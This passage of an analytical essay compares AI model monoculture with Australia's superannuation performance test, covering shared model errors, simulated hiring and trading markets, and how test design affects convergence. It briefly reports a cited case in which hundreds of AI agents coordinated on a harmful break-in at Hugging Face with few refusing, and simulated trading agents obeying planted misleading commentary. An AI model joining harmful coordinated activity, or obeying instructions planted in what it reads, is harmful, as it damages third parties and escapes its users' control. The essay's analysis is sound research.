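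Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the model, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each pursues its own interest. In the example above, it is 1.15 times as large (92% against 80%). The researchers find their result reassuring, though a loss of up to half is still large. The result also assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee is therefore weakest for shared blind spots. An algorithm that consistently underrates some group, for example, violates this assumption, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the bias can be.

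### Why applicants may gain on average

Peng and Garg (2023) reply in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that studies of universal rejection ignore how employers fill their jobs. If 1,000 people compete for 500 positions and firms fill them all, 500 people will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Anyone who scores well on a shared algorithm gets offers from all the firms and can take their favourite, whereas people hired by firms that judge independently usually have fewer offers to choose from, and often none from the firm they wanted most. Applicants therefore do better on average with a shared algorithm.

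Different people lose out, though. One unlucky score from a shared algorithm can keep a strong applicant out of every firm. When many firms evaluate applicants independently, a strong applicant will almost certainly impress at least one of them, so firms hire better people. Independent evaluation also favours people who can apply to many firms, because each application is another chance.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants got closest to their first choices when every firm used the same model, as Peng and Garg predicted. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, which also fits the theory. But firms did best with the newest models. Those models shared more errors than a random selection did, but in this case their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

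The argument that applicants gain depends on a fixed number of jobs. The number of loans or chatbot answers isn't fixed. A bank can make fewer loans if its software rejects more applicants, and if every chatbot refuses the same reasonable request, no other user gets an answer instead. Likewise, nobody benefits when five models miss the same software fault.

### When many agents react alike

Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared what remained. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in the remaining part, whether or not the same company had made both.

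Averaging many traders' decisions removes their individual quirks but not the ones they share. If each trader's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders are added, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight such models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, whereas averaging eight independent ones would reduce it to less than 0.003.

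Acting alike helped when the models had good information. In a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the share's true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI agents made up the whole market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline.

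The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly reflect the agents' willingness to follow instructions. Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't show that a mixture of rival models would behave the same way. If rival models do share such weaknesses, material designed to mislead one could mislead many at once.

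When Colombia's pension funds bought shares to match one another, the prices of those shares began to move more closely together. This is a real example of investors affecting prices by acting alike, but the managers were human and were responding to a penalty.

### Has it happened?

None of these studies documents a case in which models from several developers failed together in real use and caused harm.

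| Finding | Models from several developers? | Observed in real use? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial systems fail on the same items | Yes | No, on test data | Not measured |
| Software recommends rejecting the same applicants | No, one supplier | Yes | Rejections recommended, but final decisions unknown |
| Judges overrate models that share their errors | Yes | No, calculated from test answers | Misleading scores |
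| Simulated firms reject the same applicants | Yes | No | Simulated |
| Trading agents follow the same misleading commentary | No, one model at a time | No | Simulated |

Rival models could all miss a serious software fault, or all mislead the public in the same way. Such joint failures are still conjecture, but the evidence that models share errors makes them plausible.

Tieman and Markou cite the real break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a case where hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity and few refused. But the agents were all OpenAI's, so the break-in shows that many copies of similar models can fail together, not that rival developers' models do.

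Spiro tested for a less dramatic harm, the spread of models' shared errors to people, using 179 forecasting questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models and described the monoculture as "built but not yet activated". However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its own estimate, and its forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

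People may also fail to recognise a joint failure. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan sees only its own decision, and a company whose models all approve a faulty program sees no disagreement to investigate. Someone would have to collect the mistakes from several organisations and check which model each had used.

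## How test design could limit convergence, and at what cost

Evaluators choose what to measure, where to set a pass mark and which results to publish, though they can't choose developers' data or staff. Some of these choices give competitors more room to differ, but they usually make the test easier to pass, harder to understand or easier to game. Australia has debated these trade-offs in the most detail, because its government is considering changes to the pension test, partly to reduce benchmark hugging.

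### Australia's proposals

From 7 May to 19 June 2026, Australia's Treasury (2026) consulted on four kinds of change to the annual superannuation performance test. Ministers promised in Treasury's *Strengthening the Annual Superannuation Performance Test* (2026) that no reform would "water down the test". The table is based on *Proposed changes to the Superannuation Performance Test* by two lawyers, Marquet and Allen (2026).

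| Proposal | What would change |
|---|---|
| Emerging assets | A new class for assets such as venture capital and renewable energy, which the test would measure against inflation plus a fixed margin. A milder version would adjust the existing "alternatives" class. |
| Reference portfolio | The test would compare a product's whole return with that of a simple portfolio of equal volatility. |
| Routine reviews | The government would reconsider the benchmark indices, perhaps every three to five years. |
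| Wider coverage | The test would cover up to 7,500 more products, most of them sold through platforms. |

Treasury's consultation page lists the consultation as closed and gives no decision.

### A target that nobody can copy

Suppose a hospital returns 6.5% a year while the infrastructure index returns 8%. Under the present test, a fund with 5% of its money in such hospitals falls 0.075 percentage points a year behind the benchmark, which is 15% of the half-point margin. If the test instead compared hospitals with inflation plus 4%, and inflation was 2.5%, these holdings would not put the fund behind at all.

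Funds can't copy an "inflation plus 4%" target because it isn't a portfolio they can buy. But ASFA, the industry association, points out that they also couldn't eliminate their tracking error against it. The change wouldn't reduce benchmark hugging in listed shares, and the proposed cap would limit the new class to 5% of a product's planned holdings.

Funds could also game the new class. A fund that already owned a hospital could move it out of the infrastructure class and gain the same 0.075 points without investing in anything new. ASFA supports the proposal but would admit only assets that a fund buys after the change, and would permanently exclude any asset that leaves the class.

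The margin above inflation is hard to set. If it is too low, weak investments pass, and if it is too high, funds still avoid the assets the class is meant to help. The Actuaries Institute doubts that one margin could suit every eligible asset, and notes that venture capital would still look bad in its early years.

### Would a reference portfolio just move the hugging?

The reference portfolio would be a mixture of a few standard investments, such as cash and shares. Suppose cash earned 3% a year with no volatility, and shares earned 9% with a volatility of 12%. A portfolio with two thirds in shares and the rest in cash would have earned 7% with a volatility of 8%. With the present half-point margin, any product with that volatility would pass if it earned 6.7% and fail if it earned 6.3%, whatever it held.

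The new test would also fail some funds that carry out a poor plan well. A bond-only fund that earned 3% with 5% volatility can pass today by matching the bond index, but the reference portfolio with the same volatility would have earned 5.5%.

The Actuaries Institute prefers the reference portfolio to the other single-measure tests, partly because funds would no longer have to watch a separate index for each type of asset. Unusual assets would not need a special class, because only their effect on the whole portfolio's return and volatility would count.

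At present, each fund's benchmark follows the fund's own planned asset mix. Under the proposal, all funds with the same volatility would face the same benchmark, and the safest way to pass would be to hold the same mix as the benchmark. ASFA thinks funds would then hug the benchmark in their whole asset mix, rather than in their holdings within each type of asset. It cites a June 2026 article by David Bell and Geoff Warren for the risks.

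If the yearly gap between infrastructure's return and the reference portfolio's has a standard deviation of 10 points, a fund with a fifth of its money in infrastructure and the rest in the reference portfolio would have a tracking error of 2 points. The fund would have about a 21% chance of failing a ten-year test even if infrastructure earned the same on average. ASFA warns that a general move to more concentrated portfolios would create systemic risk, meaning that many funds could suffer the same losses at once.

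Australia's two largest funds, which both have to pass the test, object too. AustralianSuper told Treasury that the design could create "a structural incentive to narrow portfolios", according to *AustralianSuper rejects key super test reform proposal* (Suljanovic, 2026). Australian Retirement Trust also warned of systemic risk, according to Investment Magazine. InvestorDaily's *Funds views on superannuation performance test enhancement diverge* reports that AustralianSuper had itself earlier suggested a simple reference portfolio, arguing that more detailed benchmarks would probably reinforce benchmark hugging.

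The new test might also draw some funds toward private assets instead of toward shares and cash. Owners value private assets by appraisal, which makes their recorded returns look smoother than they are. The Actuaries Institute acknowledges that this smoothing would favour funds with many private assets. If a fund's true volatility is 10% but its recorded volatility is 8%, its benchmark return in the example would be 7% instead of 8%. That one-point advantage is twice the half-point margin.

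Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. APRA, the regulator, already publishes comparisons with a simple portfolio, but these don't carry the legal test's penalties. *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), by the law firm Allens, calls the proposal "effectively a complete redesign". A University of Sydney submission recommends running any such test in the background before replacing the current one. That would show which products would have failed, but not how funds would change their investments to avoid failing.

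### Fixed pass marks and wider margins

When funds are judged against their peers, copying one another protects them, and a fixed pass mark removes that protection. The closest evidence that this matters comes from British local authorities' funds, which kept using peer averages and herded more than other funds, but they were unusual in other ways too. Colombia's reform loosened its peer comparison without abolishing it. The case for switching completely to a fixed pass mark is therefore mostly theoretical.

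A fixed standard can also become unfair or out of date. If funds had to return inflation plus 4% to pass, a market crash could make them all fail. Comparing them with a market index is fairer because the index falls too, but it gives them a portfolio to copy. In AI, a pass mark that is demanding for this year's models may be trivial for next year's, so somebody has to keep raising it.

A wider margin lets funds depart further from the benchmark. The table uses the same ten-year test and normal distribution as before. The last two columns are for funds with a tracking error of 1 point.

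| Margin below the benchmark | Highest tracking error for an average fund with a 5% risk of failing | Chance of failing a fund that expects to trail by 0.7 points a year | Chance of failing a fund that expects to trail by 1.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.75 points | 1.4 points | 44% | 99% |
| 1 point | 1.9 points | 17% | 94% |
| 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 0.6% | 50% |

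Doubling the margin from 0.5 to 1 percentage point doubles the tracking error that an average fund can take on. The test would still catch most very poor funds, but it would miss most of those that trail the benchmark by 0.7 points a year, a shortfall of about A$350 a year for a member with A$50,000. The Actuaries Institute wants a margin of more than 0.5 points if Australia adopts a reference portfolio, to allow for volatile products and private assets.

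Of all the design choices, widening the permitted margin has the best evidence from practice, because Colombian funds herded less after their margin was widened. The drawback may be harder to accept in AI safety. If a standard requires 90% acceptable answers, a wider margin might lower that to 85%, which would allow 50% more unacceptable answers.

### More than one yardstick

Chant West (2023), the pension research firm, objects to deciding a fund's future on one measure over one period. Bell has proposed adding a measure of risk-adjusted returns to the existing test, and the Conexus Institute, which he directs, wants to use the two side by side. A second measure could give funds more freedom or less, depending on whether they have to satisfy both.

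| Chance of failing | Average fund | Fund that expects to trail by 0.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 6% | 74% |
| Two tests, and the fund must pass both | 11% | 93% |
| Two tests, and the fund must pass at least one | 0.3% | 54% |

These figures assume a tracking error of 1 point and independent results. Two real tests of the same fund would overlap, so the real figures would be closer to the first row. Requiring funds to pass both tests gives them more reason to be cautious, while accepting a pass on either gives them more freedom but also gives it to weak funds.

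The Actuaries Institute's plan for moving to a reference portfolio would work in the second way. For five years, a product that failed the new test would be assessed again under the old one. In the long run, the Institute would prefer several measures, or discretion for APRA where the test doesn't suit a product. Discretion would help funds with unusual strategies, but it would also give poor performers a chance to persuade APRA not to fail them.

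ASFA suggests letting funds choose from a menu of approved indices for each type of asset, mainly to make index providers compete on price. Funds that chose different indices would at least stay close to different portfolios. To stop funds from picking whichever index had done worst, ASFA would make them choose in advance and change only every three to five years, or after events such as a strategic review. But if the approved indices were close substitutes, the menu would add little variety.

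### Hidden questions and changing tests

If an AI evaluator keeps its questions private or replaces them regularly, developers can't train on the exact questions, but they can still train on similar tasks. Arena's visitors supply new requests every day, and Meta still customised a model for them. American banks also grew more alike while the Federal Reserve kept its stress-test models secret. Secrecy therefore does more to keep scores accurate than to keep models varied.

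Changing which skills the test covers should do more, at least to keep developers from all neglecting the same skills. Suppose an evaluator draws 5 of 20 skills at random each year and announces them only after developers have submitted their models. A developer that ignores one skill has a 25% chance of being tested on it in any year, and a 68% chance of being tested on it at least once in four years. Under a fixed, published list that omits the skill, the chance is zero. But developers might all respond by working on the same 20 skills, which would make their models better without making them more varied.

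Changing a test's questions makes scores harder to compare over time. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, two models that had tied got different scores, although neither had changed. An evaluator can retest old models on new questions, but only while developers keep those models available. Keeping a test private also makes it harder for outsiders to check it for mistakes.

Australia's routine reviews would be a slower form of the same idea. They are the least disputed of Treasury's options, with support from ASFA, the Actuaries Institute and AustralianSuper. But ASFA warns that funds might rearrange their investments in anticipation of a new benchmark, which would distort results during the review. Marquet and Allen add that political disagreements about the test could make reviews a source of uncertainty. AI evaluators have replaced tests many times, but no published study seems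 to have checked whether models became less alike afterwards.

### Rewarding different strengths

In the leaderboard model by Raman and colleagues, every developer faces the same weights, which can align developers even when they are good at different things. Pursuing different rankings could instead lead developers with the same strengths to build different models. Suppose one developer cares only about a leaderboard that favors coding, and an equally capable developer cares only about one that favors writing by the same amount. The results below come from solving the model's equations with the same costs as in the earlier example.

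| Weights on the first leaderboard (coding, writing) | Weights on the second | Similarity of the developers' profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1.00 |
| 55%, 45% | 45%, 55% | 0.97 |
| 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% | 0.86 |
| 67%, 33% | 33%, 67% | 0.54 |
| 75%, 25% | 25%, 75% | 0 |

Even identical developers can specialise if the two leaderboards use very different weights, though small differences have little effect. But if customers averaged the two leaderboards, both developers would face equal weights again and the similarity would return to 1. Arena already publishes separate rankings by category, yet developers' relative strengths there have recently been shrinking, so separate rankings are evidently not enough by themselves to prevent convergence.

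An evaluator could also replace the plain win rate with the kind of weighted win rate that Donahue and Raghavan think can encourage specialisation. It could, for example, weight each win by how much better the winning answer is. In this invented example, an existing model scores 70 in both coding and writing, and the better answer always wins. A new developer can build either a slightly better copy of that model or a specialist.

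| | Copy (72 in both) | Specialist (90 in coding, 50 in writing) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the existing model | 100% | 50% |
| Average winning margin, counting losses as zero | 2 | 10 |
| Average quality for someone who uses only the new model | 72 | 70 |
| Average quality for someone who uses the better model for each task | 72 | 80 |

The copy scores higher on plain win rate, although the specialist is far more useful to people who switch between models. People who use one model for everything are slightly better off with the copy, so they would lose out from the change. An evaluator would also have to measure the size of each win, which a simple vote between two answers doesn't record.

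### Publishing the errors that models share

A leaderboard could show how often each pair of models makes the same mistakes. Someone choosing a second model to check the first could then pick one that makes different mistakes, which would give developers a commercial reason to offer such models. The calculation takes little work, since researchers have already done it with answers from two public leaderboards. The incentive remains untested, because no developer in those studies was competing to reduce the overlap between its model's mistakes and those of other models.

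Error agreement has two weaknesses as a target. Its value depends on the null model, so an evaluator that published a single figure would be taking a side in the unsettled dispute over which null model to use. A developer could also lower the figure by making its model give odd answers when unsure, without making the model more useful.

Evaluators could count the questions that a model gets right and all its main rivals miss. This count would be harder to manipulate, because only correct answers would raise it. But the answer key is most likely to be wrong on questions that nearly every model misses, so people would need to check those by hand. If the questions are private, the evaluator can still number them and publish which ones each model missed, so that other researchers can apply their own null models.

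### How far developers can avoid shared errors

Even with the right incentive, developers may not be able to build accurate models that fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues examine how to train several accurate models on a single dataset so that they rarely all get the same case wrong, and the technical limits of doing so.

One round of training has some chance, q, of producing a model that gets a particular case wrong. If k models each learn from independent data, the chance that they all get it wrong is qᵏ. When q is 10%, five models have a 1 in 100,000 chance of all failing. If they learn from the same data, the chance that all five fail could stay close to 10%.

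When a model fails because of its data, for instance because they happen to include nobody from a small group, training it again on the same data does little good. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data required grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance of a joint failure. In their example of a missing group, a dataset t times the basic size leaves the group out with a probability of about e⁻ᵗ. Cutting that probability tenfold, from 37% to 3.7%, takes a dataset about 3.3 times the basic size, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3 times the basic size.

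In other cases the data are adequate but training fails because of its random choices, so retraining with new ones can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "replicable" methods, which almost always produce the same model from a fresh sample if the random choices stay the same. Their failures therefore depend mostly on the random choices and little on the sample, so each new set of choices gives a new chance of success.

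Replicability is stricter than the problem requires, and the researchers recommend it only to people who want it for other reasons. The alternative is to divide the data and train each model on its own part. When some rule in the class being learned fits every case, the worst-case average rate at which two models trained on separate halves are both wrong falls faster with more data than the error rate of one model trained on all of it.

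These theorems cover yes-or-no classification where one organisation trains all the models, so they apply only loosely to rival language models. Still, they suggest that rewarding models on a leaderboard for making different errors from each other would achieve more if developers could get different data. If developers all bought the same data, changing their training methods might not make up for the gaps in it.

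### The case for one common test

The Grattan Institute's *Submission to the Treasury review of the YFYS performance test* (2024) opposed special treatment for any investment unless there was evidence of material harm. A common test holds everyone to the same minimum and makes it harder to argue for special exemptions.

A common test also makes it harder for developers to pick flattering results. If five equally good developers compete on ten independent leaderboards, each has a 20% chance of leading any given one and an 89% chance of leading at least one, which it can then advertise. With a single leaderboard, only one developer could advertise a lead, although that lead would still be luck.

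Offering a variety of tests can be riskier for safety than for other qualities. If developers could choose among several safety tests and had to pass only one, a dangerous product could reach the market. A second ranking with different weights may confuse customers, but it doesn't create that danger. An evaluator could therefore keep one demanding minimum for serious risks and allow many rankings of everything else, though no one has tested whether this combination would make models less alike.

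Treasury's proposal to widen the test, which now covers about 62% of members' savings in APRA-regulated funds, involves the same trade-off. The Actuaries Institute worries that leaving products out encourages funds to steer members towards them, possibly at higher fees. According to Suljanovic, AustralianSuper cites APRA data in which about 35% of the products in one large untested group were underperforming. The group consists of products that outside managers direct and that funds don't sell through platforms.

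ASFA replies that some products are designed for something other than the highest return. A retirement product that protects people's capital or guarantees an income will usually earn less than the market, and a common test would penalise it for doing what its buyers wanted. A general index would likewise penalise an AI model built only for translation or medical records.
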